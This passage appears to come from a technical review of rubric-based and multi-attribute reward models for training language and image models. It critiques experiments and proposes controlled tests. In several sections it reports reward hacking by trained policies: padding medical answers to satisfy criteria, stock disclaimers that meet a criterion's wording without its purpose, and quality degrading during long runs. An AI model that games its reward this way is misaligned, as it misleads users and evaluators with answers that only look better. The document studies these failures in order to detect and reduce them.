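π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the reference model. Suppose the real quality of the reference model's outputs ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The rewards have the same distribution, but they may rank the outputs wrongly. With β = 0.1, the tenth of outputs with the highest rewards gets 63 percent of the probability after training, and the bottom half gets less than 1 percent.

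If the rewards are correct, average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.90. It still reaches 0.90 if the reward model ranks the worst half of the outputs in reverse order, but only 0.60 if the model reverses the best half. A reward model therefore has to be most accurate on the best outputs, which are also the hardest to tell apart.

Rubrics can easily fail to separate good answers, because good answers often meet the same criteria. In one of the paper's examples, two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both get 18 of 20 points. To break such ties, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare the two highest-scoring answers and revise the rubric. In this example, GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one answer mentioned, and made some smaller changes. The two answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27. The researchers repeated this step with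 new pairs of top answers.

They used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions with GRPO, with GPT-4.1-mini checking the criteria. For comparison, they trained Bradley–Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of answers. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Reward in training | Win rate (%) | HealthBench |
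|---|---|---|
| Single score, learned from the policy's own answers | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| Single score, learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| Single score, learned from both | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of Gemini answers | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs of Gemini answers | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4 | 35.1 |

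The rubric written from the prompt alone had a lower win rate than the single score learned from the policy's own answers, and did no better on HealthBench. Decomposition helped only after the rubric writer had seen excellent answers. The fairest comparison is between the rubric refined with four Gemini pairs and the single score learned from both kinds of answers. Their win rates were nearly equal, but the rubric scored 3.2 points higher on HealthBench.

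Even in this comparison, the scorers differed. GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubric, whereas a reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the single score. A useful additional baseline would have GPT-4.1-mini read the same Gemini answers and give one overall score.

In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics improved at first, then declined on both win rate and the professional benchmarks. Splitting the reward into criteria therefore did not prevent reward hacking. With the most refined rubrics, the decline began only late in training. None of these longer runs used a single-score reward, so they show only that more refined rubrics delay reward hacking.

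GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose one model for both tasks so that disagreements between two models would not affect the comparison. HealthBench is a more independent check because its criteria come from physicians.

The measurements only partly fit the theory. On pairs of strong answers, refining the rubrics with four Gemini pairs raised their agreement with GPT-4.1 from 40.3 to 49.2 percent, with ties counted as errors. Rubrics refined with answers from 16 models produced a better policy but agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly less often, at 47.9 percent.

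Attribute ratings can also protect against reward hacking when the policy trains on a single score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one reward model to output both a Bradley–Terry score s and a set of attribute scores. The attribute scores come from regression heads trained on HelpSteer2's ratings. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley–Terry and regression losses. Both losses update the same underlying model, so the attribute ratings also affect s.

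They used this reward model to train gemma-2B-it, a small language model, with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a second model to estimate the baseline. The prompts and the reward model's training data came from different datasets, which makes reward hacking more likely. To measure real quality, they used a "gold" score from a larger reward model that was not used in training. They also tested best-of-n selection, which draws up to 405 answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward.

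One baseline averaged the scores of two separately trained models, one for overall preference and one for attributes. Training a policy on this average steadily raised the gold score. But in best-of-n selection, the average did worse than the overall preference score alone because the attribute model was weak. The reward model trained jointly on preference and attributes did best in both tests. Its overall preference score worked about as well alone as when averaged with its attribute scores, so the attributes helped mainly by improving that score.

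This is evidence about resistance to reward hacking, although the gold score also comes from a model and could have its own flaws. When the reward model was built on the larger Mistral-7B, even optimizing for the ordinary single score led to no clear hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, but joint training still led to higher gold scores.

The benefit could come from the additional ratings rather than from splitting quality into attributes. A smaller experiment partly controls for this by deriving the preference pairs from the same UltraFeedback ratings used to train the attribute scores. On RewardBench, the ordinary single-score model got 52.9, the attribute model got 50.0, and the single score from joint training got 56.4. All three models were weak, since guessing would give about 50, but their order supports using attribute ratings to train a single score.

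Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that any answer with single score s has an average attribute score of at least c·s − ε, where c and ε are constants. They conclude that a high single score guarantees reasonable attribute scores. But they assume that the model's internal vectors have limited length, which limits both scores, so the inequality always holds for a large enough ε. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small, which the theorem doesn't show.

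### Averaging seven judgments of a painting

In an experiment with image models in *Beyond Binary Preference* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), averaging the attributes into one score removed all the benefit of training. The researchers worked with painting experts to define seven dimensions, such as composition and colour, and divided them into 246 pairs of positive and negative attributes. An automatic annotator labelled 10,277 paintings with these attributes. Ten people checked 100 of the paintings and confirmed 89 percent of the labels.

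Their method, Complex Preference Optimization (CPO), extends DPO, so the model learns from existing pictures and no judge scores its outputs during training. They first fine-tune an "expert" image model on prompts that include the attribute labels. The expert then receives a painting with added noise and predicts that noise in two ways. The good prediction is

z = (1 − ω) · (prediction for the negative attributes) + ω · (prediction for the prompt with positive attributes)

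With ω = 2, this is twice the positive prediction minus the negative one. The negative prediction steers toward a version of the picture with its faults. The final model receives only the ordinary prompt and learns to match the positive prediction and move away from the negative one.

Meng and colleagues compared the full set of attributes with two simpler signals. One averages the seven dimensions into a single score, and the other labels each dimension as winning or losing. In the table, faults are the average number of negative attributes the automatic annotator found per picture, over 300 pictures. FID measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones, so lower is better. Higher is better for ImageReward and HPSv2.

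| Training signal | Faults per picture | FID | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 5.84 | 89.5 | 0.518 | 0.265 |
| Average of seven dimensions | 5.84 | 92.0 | 0.519 | 0.265 |
| One binary label per dimension | 5.27 | 87.4 | 0.930 | 0.292 |
| All attributes | 5.18 | 87.4 | 0.931 | 0.304 |

Training on the average hardly changed the model, except that its FID got slightly worse. Averaging might be the cause, because most paintings have both strengths and faults, and their average scores may be too similar for the model to learn much from them. But the run may also have failed for another reason, such as a badly scaled signal. A single signal can change this model substantially, since ordinary DPO on overall preferences raised ImageReward to 0.919, although it reduced faults only to 5.79.

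With FLUX, a stronger image model, ordinary DPO reduced faults from 5.12 to 4.40, and CPO reduced them to 3.78. DPO, which uses a single preference signal, thus achieved more than half of CPO's reduction.

The case for using 246 pairs of attributes instead of seven labels is weak. The full set removed only 0.09 more faults per picture than the seven labels did, while raising ω from 1 to 3 with the same attributes removed 0.39, lowering the average from 5.26 to 4.87. If fault counts follow a Poisson distribution, each average over 300 pictures has a standard error of about 0.13, which is larger than the 0.09 difference. The full method's lead on HPSv2 also disappears at ω = 1.5 and ω = 2.5, where it scored 0.284 and 0.287, compared with 0.292 for the seven labels.

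The annotator that labelled the training data also counted the faults, so CPO may partly have learned to satisfy this annotator. A study with ten people trained in art or design provides better evidence. They preferred CPO's pictures to those from ordinary DPO 84 percent of the time with FLUX and 63.5 percent with SDXL, where both models had an extra stage of training. The study did not include the model trained on averaged scores, however, so it doesn't test the effect of averaging.

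CPO was also unstable at first, despite its detailed attributes. In training, one gradient pulls the model's prediction toward the good prediction and another pushes it away from the bad one. As training succeeds, the pull weakens and the push grows, so avoiding faults dominates training. For example, if the model's prediction lies 1 unit from the good prediction and 4 units from the bad one, the gradients have lengths of 2 and 8, apart from a shared factor. Meng and colleagues keep the direction of the push but shorten it to the length of the pull, which is 2 in this example.

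This made the loss curves much smoother but reduced faults only from 5.21 to 5.18. The improvement in training stability did not come from decomposition, since both versions used the full attributes. Meng and colleagues note that the same imbalance affects other DPO-based methods for image models.

### When finer feedback does not help

More detailed human feedback doesn't always produce a better reward model. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim et al., 2024) compared fine-grained with coarse feedback on generated images. Fine-grained feedback could help in controlled settings where the relevant attributes were known, but in some other settings it led to worse models for the same budget. One likely reason is that detailed ratings take longer, so a developer can afford fewer of them.

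Choosing the wrong attributes can also cancel the benefit. One method in *Rubrics as Rewards* judged every answer by the same four criteria: whether it was correct, complete, concise and helpful. Gunjal and colleagues report that this fixed list underperformed because it missed common mistakes and the requirements of individual questions. Changing the weights to suit the prompt, as Weisz and colleagues propose, would not fully solve this problem, because reweighting cannot add a missing criterion, such as one about the safe initial dose of sodium bicarbonate.

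Decomposed rewards can also supplement a good single score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment that used automatic checking for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either reward alone, but it also covered a wider range of tasks, so the result does not show that a rubric would improve training on problems that code can already check.

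### A test that isolates decomposition

To isolate the effect of decomposition, a researcher would have to give the judge the same information and the same number of calls in each condition. The experiment could have four conditions for a rubric with eight criteria.

| Condition | What the judge reads with each answer | What the judge returns in eight calls | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | The prompt | Eight overall scores | Their average |
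| Guided score | The prompt and the full rubric | Eight overall scores | Their average |
| Decomposed score | The prompt and the full rubric | One score for each criterion | Weighted sum with fixed weights |
| Context-weighted score | The prompt and the full rubric | One score for each criterion | Weighted sum with weights set from the prompt |

The difference between the plain and guided scores would measure the value of the rubric's information. The difference between the guided and decomposed scores would measure the value of splitting the judgment. Comparing the two weighted sums would show whether setting the weights from the prompt helps. All four conditions should use the same judge model, and every call should use the same scale, because a coarser scale produces more ties. A rubric that draws on reference answers should stay the same in the three conditions that use it.

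The closest existing comparison is in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which tested two rubric methods and found that a single rating did better overall than a weighted sum. The weighted sum had the advantage of more verdicts, since the judge assessed each criterion separately and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. But each verdict was only yes or no, and the weights were set by hand, so better scoring or weighting might have changed the result.

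Experiments could use the same four conditions to test all three kinds of stability, through repeated scoring, blind human ratings and repeated training runs. The training runs should be long enough for reward hacking to appear. In *Chasing the Tail*, with the best rubrics, it appeared only late in training.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary by chance. Two apparently identical set-ups in *Rubrics as Rewards* scored 35.9 and 37.2, which suggests a standard deviation between runs of about 0.9 points. This estimate is very rough because it uses only two scores. If it is right, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80 percent probability would take about five runs per condition, and detecting a 1-point difference about 15.

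## What attribute scores explain

Weisz and colleagues also expect a multi-attribute reward to be easier to interpret than a single score. This could mean that the total splits exactly into weighted parts, which a weighted sum guarantees. It could also mean that each part measures the attribute it is named after, or that the parts match people's reasons for preferring one output to another, but a weighted sum guarantees neither of these.

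### What the arithmetic guarantees

When the weights depend only on the prompt, the gap in reward between two outputs is the weighted sum of the gaps in their attribute scores. In the earlier example of pictures A and B, with the weights for a poster, A's reward is 0.23 higher than B's because A gains 0.30 from text and loses 0.04 on anatomy and 0.03 on composition. GRPO divides all three parts by the same standard deviation, so the gap in advantage splits in the same proportions.

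When a reward is the sum of attribute scores, a developer can trace a surprising reward to a particular score. But the developer can't tell from the sum whether that score measures the attribute it is named after. The scores would add up just as exactly if someone had swapped the labels "anatomy" and "composition", or if the anatomy judge had been responding to bright colours.

A single score can be split exactly too. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that does this for reward models built on language models. One of them is Skywork, which has 32 layers and returns one number. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both add their output to a running vector. The reward is a linear function of the final vector (apart from a rescaling step), so

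r = u · h₀ + Σ (u · attention output + u · feed-forward output) + c

where h₀ is the vector before the first layer, u and c are fixed, and the sum runs over all layers. For one pair of answers, the largest term was 5.60 points from the last feed-forward block. This is a correct account of the arithmetic, but it doesn't tell a developer what was good about the better answer. Attribute scores are more useful only if their names are accurate.

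### Whether a score measures what its name says

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of pictures from 14 open image models. Each person judged about 30 pairs, rating on a five-step scale which picture was better overall and on each of six attributes. The table shows how strongly several models' ratings correlated with these human ratings. PickScore and HPSv2 give only an overall score.

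| Model | Aesthetics | Composition | Style | Artifacts | Anatomy | Requested objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| PickScore | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.50 |
| HPSv2 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.40 |

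All the models' scores for overall quality correlate only modestly with people's ratings, though Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the two align well. The general-purpose judges perform about as well as the specialised reward models. By comparison, college students' ratings of some of the same material correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88.

Anatomy does not stand out in this table. To test it alone, the team rendered 50,000 pictures of a 3D human body, half of them with abnormal joint positions, and asked whether the body was anatomically correct. In similar tests, the team asked whether two objects were in the stated positions and whether a picture had the stated style. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers.

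| Who answered | Anatomy | Composition | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2 | 99 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6 | 75.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0 | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| Best fine-tuned model for each task | 57.6 | 91.2 | 81.8 |

Random guessing would get about 50 percent on anatomy, so GPT-4o and Claude were barely better than chance. They often called energetic poses, such as kicking a ball, impossible. When the team asked them for the joint angles first, the angles were reasonable, but accuracy was still only 46 percent for GPT and Gemini and 54 percent for Claude. Fine-tuning hardly helped. According to the paper's appendix, the model that reached 57.6 percent was not trained on anatomy pictures, and the best model that was trained on them reached 55.4 percent.

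One likely reason GPT-4o agreed with people about anatomy in the first test but failed this one is that a picture with better anatomy often comes from a better image model and looks better in other ways. A judge that responds to general quality would then often agree with people about anatomy without detecting any deformed limbs. With the rendered bodies, general quality doesn't indicate which anatomy is better. The first test was also easier in some respects, since it compared two pictures and its definition of anatomy included the shapes of objects. Agreement with human ratings on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that a score measures its attribute. A developer also needs to test the score on pairs that differ in that attribute and little else.

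These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. After fine-tuning, VisionReward answered most questions about fine detail and the human body correctly, so the weakness isn't inherent in vision-language models.

Other controlled tests have found that scores can depend on things other than the attribute they are named for. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels without changing their descriptions, then converted the judges' scores back to the original scale. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores agreed with the original scores no better than those from an ordinary repeat did, and usually less well. *Value Entanglement* (2026) had language models rate the economic value of sentences that also varied in moral value. Removing the models' internal direction for morality raised the correlation between their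 ratings and the true economic values from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so the ratings had partly reflected moral approval.

An attribute name can also mean different things to a judge and to human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges came closest to human raters when a rubric described something visible in the text, such as verbosity in HelpSteer2. They did worse when the meaning of a rubric level depended on the raters' background knowledge, such as what to expect from an essay by someone learning English.

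Naming a reward model's parts after it has learned them is no easier. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), a reward model learned its own set of specialised parts, and five annotators looked at the prompts that activated each part most. They found these prompts significantly more coherent than those for the comparison models, but did not rate the written descriptions of the parts significantly higher.

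### Whether the parts match people's reasons

Even accurate attribute scores may not reflect why people prefer an output. Parthasarathy and colleagues also calculated how strongly each attribute rating correlated with the overall rating from the same source. In people's ratings, every attribute correlated strongly except the presence of requested objects, which did correlate strongly in Claude's ratings. Aesthetics was emphasized in GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings, as it was in people's. A judge can therefore often pick the same winner as people while weighting the attributes differently.

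People's ratings of different attributes also tended to rise and fall together, while GPT-4o's were almost unrelated to one another. Parthasarathy and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not yet reason about these attributes as people do. But people rated all seven attributes on one form, whereas the models rated one attribute per prompt. Rating attributes together tends to strengthen the halo effect, so some of the correlation in the human ratings may come from the form. Random errors in the models' ratings would also lower their correlations.

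These correlations should not be used directly as weights. If almost every picture contained the requested objects, their presence could hardly affect which picture people preferred, even if people cared a great deal when an object was missing.

A related test compares a judge's overall verdict with its own criterion scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) fits a regression that predicts the verdict from those scores, including squared terms and interactions between criteria. It cites earlier results in which the scores explained from 10 percent of the variance in verdicts (DeepSeek-R1-32B) to 74 percent (GPT-4o-mini). The higher figure is close to the share of variance in people's helpfulness ratings that the HelpSteer attributes explained. The paper attributes the unexplained part to implicit bias, but it would also include random error and legitimate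 reasons missing from the rubric. A judge near the bottom of that range would give a policy very different rewards depending on whether the trainer used its verdict or added up its criterion scores.

### Looking inside ArmoRM

If an attribute model really judges safety and correctness separately, different parts of its network might do the work. Nadaf looked for this in ArmoRM, whose 19 attribute scores are weighted according to the prompt, and in the single-score Skywork model. The test used about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench in four groups: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. For each group, Nadaf identified the ten blocks with the largest direct contributions to the reward. In Skywork, any two groups had nine or all ten of these blocks in common. In ArmoRM, they had six to eight. (The paper reports these as overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00 and 0.43 to 0.67, counting the shared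 blocks as a fraction of all blocks on either list.)

Most of the leading blocks were the same across the four groups, so Nadaf's conclusion that ArmoRM uses components specific to each dimension is only partly true. The groups are also kinds of test question, not ArmoRM's own attributes. The analysis uses the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 heads without the gating network, so it doesn't examine the reward that ArmoRM produces. Finding out whether the safety head relies on different blocks from the helpfulness heads would require analysing each head separately, which the library allows.

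It is also unclear whether splitting the reward caused the difference between the two models. ArmoRM's developers froze the underlying layers before adding the attribute heads, so training on attributes cannot have made those layers specialised. Running the same analysis on ArmoRM's starting model, with its original single-score head, would show how much difference the new heads made.

The method measures only what each block adds directly to the final score. An early block can matter more through its effect on later ones. To measure this, Nadaf replaced each block's output on the better answer with its output on the worse answer and recorded how much the reward changed. These changes had little relation to the direct contributions, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork pair, replacing the first feed-forward block's output changed the reward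 by 30.3 points, while replacing the outputs of the late blocks with the largest direct contributions had almost no effect.

Nadaf explains the weak effect of late blocks by saying that parallel paths compensate for them, but this can't be right for the last block, because no later block could compensate for it. The weak effect may instead come from the procedure, which replaces outputs token by token only up to the length of the shorter answer. The model computes the reward from the last token, so if the worse answer is shorter, the replacement never reaches that token and changing the last block has no effect. The experiment also used only one pair from each of three groups. The experiment is a good reason not to treat direct contributions as causes, but the correlations are not reliable.

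### Weights as explanations of what communities value

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) interprets a model's weights as a description of what people value. The model uses 19 attributes to predict which of two Reddit comments received more net votes. Nine attributes describe style, such as humour and politeness, and ten describe values, such as tradition and security. Verbosity and stimulation had the highest weights in r/AskHistorians, while sarcasm and directness had the highest in r/MaliciousCompliance. These profiles sound plausible, but different profiles might sound plausible too. Empathy was among the top two attributes in r/dataisbeautiful, a community about charts.

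Li and colleagues prompted a large language model to rewrite comments at five levels of each attribute while keeping everything else the same, then used the rewrites to train small models to recognise the attributes. The small models put new rewrites in the right order at least 98.4 percent of the time. But the rewrites sometimes changed more than one attribute. In the paper's example for supportiveness, the neutral version has 18 words and the most supportive one has 49, so verbosity changed as well.

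The weights are also harder to interpret than ArmoRM's because they apply to vectors instead of attribute scores. The predicted score of a comment is

w · h + γ Σᵢ αᵢ (w · hᵢ) + b

where h represents the post and comment, hᵢ is the vector from the model for attribute i, and αᵢ is that attribute's weight. The values w, γ and b are learned. An attribute's contribution depends on w · hᵢ as well as on its weight, and it can be negative. Suppose γ is 0.5, humour has a weight of 0.6 with w · hᵢ = 0.1, and formality has a weight of 0.4 with w · hᵢ = −2. (These numbers are invented.) Humour then adds 0.03 and formality subtracts 0.40, although humour has the larger weight.

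Li and colleagues also train the model to predict preferences without the attributes, by removing the attribute vectors more and more often, reaching 80 percent of the time for the last two fifths of training. When the finished model runs without them, changing an attribute's weight cannot change the prediction. Models trained without attributes averaged 83.7 percent accuracy over 45 communities, compared with 84.9 percent for models trained with all 19. Attributes made a bigger difference in some communities, such as r/humor, where accuracy rose from 87.3 to 91.4 percent.

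The paper's examples show how easily an explanation can seem to fit. For each community, they list the same three attribute values beside a correct and a wrong prediction, so those values cannot explain why the model made either one. In one r/confession example, the text says that the model showed empathy by choosing a comment about stolen dentures over one with the words "rub it in", but according to the figure, it chose the "rub it in" comment.

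Li and colleagues checked some weights against people's votes. In r/AskHistorians, the two attributes with high weights had correlations of 0.12 and 0.10 with the votes, and two with low weights had correlations of −0.04 and −0.06. This is the expected order, but three of the four correlations come from only 100 pairs of comments each. That gives a standard error of about 0.1, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

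*PrefPalette* reports no test that changes a weight or an attribute in the trained model and checks whether the prediction changes accordingly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a suitable method, which is to make the options equal on one attribute and check whether the model's choice changes. It found that the attributes language models named as important only partly matched those that drove their choices. A researcher could test *PrefPalette* by shortening comments without removing any facts. If the weights are good explanations, the predicted score should fall more in r/AskHistorians than in r/HighQualityGifs, where verbosity has a low weight.

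When the reward is a weighted sum of explicit attribute scores, changing a weight changes the reward by a predictable amount. The effect of editing an output still has to be tested, because an edit meant to improve one attribute may affect the scores for others.

### Watching the attributes during training

Attribute scores can be useful even if they do not fully explain people's preferences. A developer who plots the average of each score during training may see a trade-off that the total score does not show. In an invented example, the weights are 0.4 for legible text, 0.4 for anatomy and 0.2 for composition. The anatomy score is the share of pictures in which every body is anatomically correct.

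| Training step | Legible text | Anatomy | Composition | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The policy's lettering has improved a great deal and its anatomy has become much worse, but someone who looked only at the total would think that the policy had stopped changing. The weighted sum neither rewards nor penalizes this exchange, so the developer has to decide whether it is acceptable.

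Real training runs show similar trade-offs, although the total also changes. In *GDPO*'s mathematics runs, correctness fell early in training, and when Xu and colleagues trained a video model on total scores, its videos lost motion.

The curves are easiest to read if the developer scores the same prompts each time and plots posters and portraits separately. Otherwise, a change in the mix of prompts could look like a change in the policy. Small movements mean little, because with 64 prompts and eight pictures per prompt, the standard error of the anatomy share at one step would be roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on how similar the pictures for each prompt are. Nadaf proposes a related safeguard for training the reward model but has not yet tried it. It would test the reward model regularly on fixed examples and raise an alarm if a known bias appeared.

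An attribute curve can reveal a problem only if its judge can detect it. If a judge has accuracy p on a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect bodies, the change it reports in the share of correct bodies is the true change multiplied by 2p − 1, provided that its error rates stay the same. If the share fell by 30 points, as in the example, a judge as accurate as the human evaluator in Parthasarathy and colleagues' test would show a fall of 17 points. GPT-4o, at 51.6 percent accuracy, would show a fall of about 1 point, too small to distinguish from noise, and the total reward would appear to rise by 0.12. To catch the problem, a developer would need people to inspect some of the pictures, even when the anatomy curve is flat.

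## How training exploits a list of attributes

### What the list leaves out

Even if a judge scores every attribute on a list correctly, the list may omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to omitted attributes when a system optimises the others. In the model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system's reward depends on fewer than L of the attributes.

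If the system settles in a state where it cannot raise the reward, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its lowest value. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

One example is a system that recommends content. A person's satisfaction is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only ad revenue and engagement. The table below uses invented values, and no attribute in it can fall below zero.

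| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but after the midway point satisfaction falls, and it ends below where it began.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. If the possible states that reach any given level of satisfaction always form a bounded set, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes satisfaction below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The recommender example doesn't meet these conditions because negative values have positive squares, so they use up the budget too, and satisfaction can never fall below −20. An example that does meet them replaces each square with an exponential, e^s, and limits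 the sum of the four to 4. Starting from zero on everything, the reward can gain at most 1.39, while the omitted attributes fall without limit for smaller and smaller gains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard to do when nobody has listed those attributes. The other is to revise the reward regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most, measured by

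(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is satisfaction. This is the satisfaction gained per unit of resources spent on attribute i. In the example it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for the other two, so rewarding revenue and engagement is the right choice. Midway it is 0.1 for all four, and the person should stop. The guarantee requires revisions before the system has moved far, and a system that never lowers an omitted attribute for no benefit. Without the latter assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

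### Omission when the policy stays near its starting point

The theorem concerns optimisation taken to its limit, whereas a KL penalty keeps a fine-tuned policy near the reference model. A short calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how this changes the result. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), apart from a constant factor. As 1/β increases, the average of an omitted attribute a changes at the rate

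dE[a] / d(1/β) = Cov(r, a)

where the covariance is over the policy's outputs for one prompt. An omitted attribute therefore falls only while outputs with higher rewards tend to have less of it. If the reward and the attribute follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, raising the average reward by one standard deviation changes the attribute by ρ standard deviations. With a correlation of −0.3, it falls by 0.3. A stronger penalty makes both changes smaller but leaves the rate of exchange the same.

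Many attributes of an answer don't compete. An answer can become clearer and more accurate at once, for example, so training on one attribute improves the other even if the list omits it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in training rewards, cites an experiment in which reversing the rubrics' criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much more gradual damage. Omitting an attribute is most dangerous when improving the listed ones directly worsens it. Length is an obvious example, because each extra fact may satisfy another criterion but also makes the answer longer and may be wrong.

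### Padding, and meeting the wording without the purpose

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this with medical questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with a KL penalty, and used GPT-OSS-120B as a fairly accurate judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it did not.

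On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers also became almost three times as long. The rubrics help explain these changes, because criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

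Padding an answer means adding material to earn credit on every criterion. A policy can also satisfy a criterion's wording without serving its purpose. If a criterion asks for advice on when to see a doctor, a stock disclaimer at the end may meet it without telling the reader which symptoms are dangerous. In both cases the judge applies the rubric correctly, so a more accurate judge would not help. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this mechanism is correlational.

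The 78.4 percent figure also calls for some caution. When the judges worked without the rubrics, their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This may be good advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. The study did not have people compare the two models' answers.

HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, and content that should be present accounts for 76 percent of its weight. In this run, the HealthBench score rose until near the end of training and then held steady, although the panel judged the answers worse overall. Part of the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Chasing the Tail* could therefore come from padding.

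A single overall score can also favour long answers, but it doesn't reward each item mentioned separately. Padding can still raise the reward when a judge uses a list of criteria but doesn't report a score for each one. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), the judges read the whole rubric and gave one rating. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GPT-4o-mini as the judge still raised the average answer length from 1,610 to 3,869 characters. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97 percent of answers reached the 4,000-character limit.

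#### Penalties for known faults

The simplest fix is to penalise the fault directly. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues added a length penalty to the run with GPT-4o-mini, the average answer fell to 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. However, that test cut off long answers, which put the run without the penalty at a disadvantage. The run without the penalty scored 0.339 in a larger test with a much higher length limit, so the penalty may have a drawback that the first test did not show.

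A penalty works only against a fault that someone has already noticed and can measure. A length penalty, for example, does not make the remaining claims true, and a policy trained to be brief might drop a useful explanation before it drops a stock disclaimer that increases its reward.

#### Criteria revised during training

Revising the criteria can catch faults that nobody foresaw. A developer compares the current policy's outputs with other outputs, identifies what makes some worse, and adds criteria for those faults. *Chasing the Tail* refined its rubrics in a similar way before training, which delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training, reweighting them or adding criteria for specific faults, but they tested none of these.

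Rewards from before and after a rubric change aren't comparable. This doesn't affect GRPO as long as all outputs in a group are scored with the same rubric, but it makes the attribute curves misleading. A developer can correct the curves by scoring a saved set of outputs with both versions of the rubric.

#### An overall score beside the attributes

A judge that gives an overall score can penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. The results for medical questions allow a rough estimate of how much weight that score would need. Using the weights and percentages above, the rubric score rose by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall quality fell by 1.02 points on a scale with a range of 6, or 0.17 of the range. If the reward combined the two scores, the trained model would receive a lower reward than the original only if the overall score had more than 44 percent of the weight.

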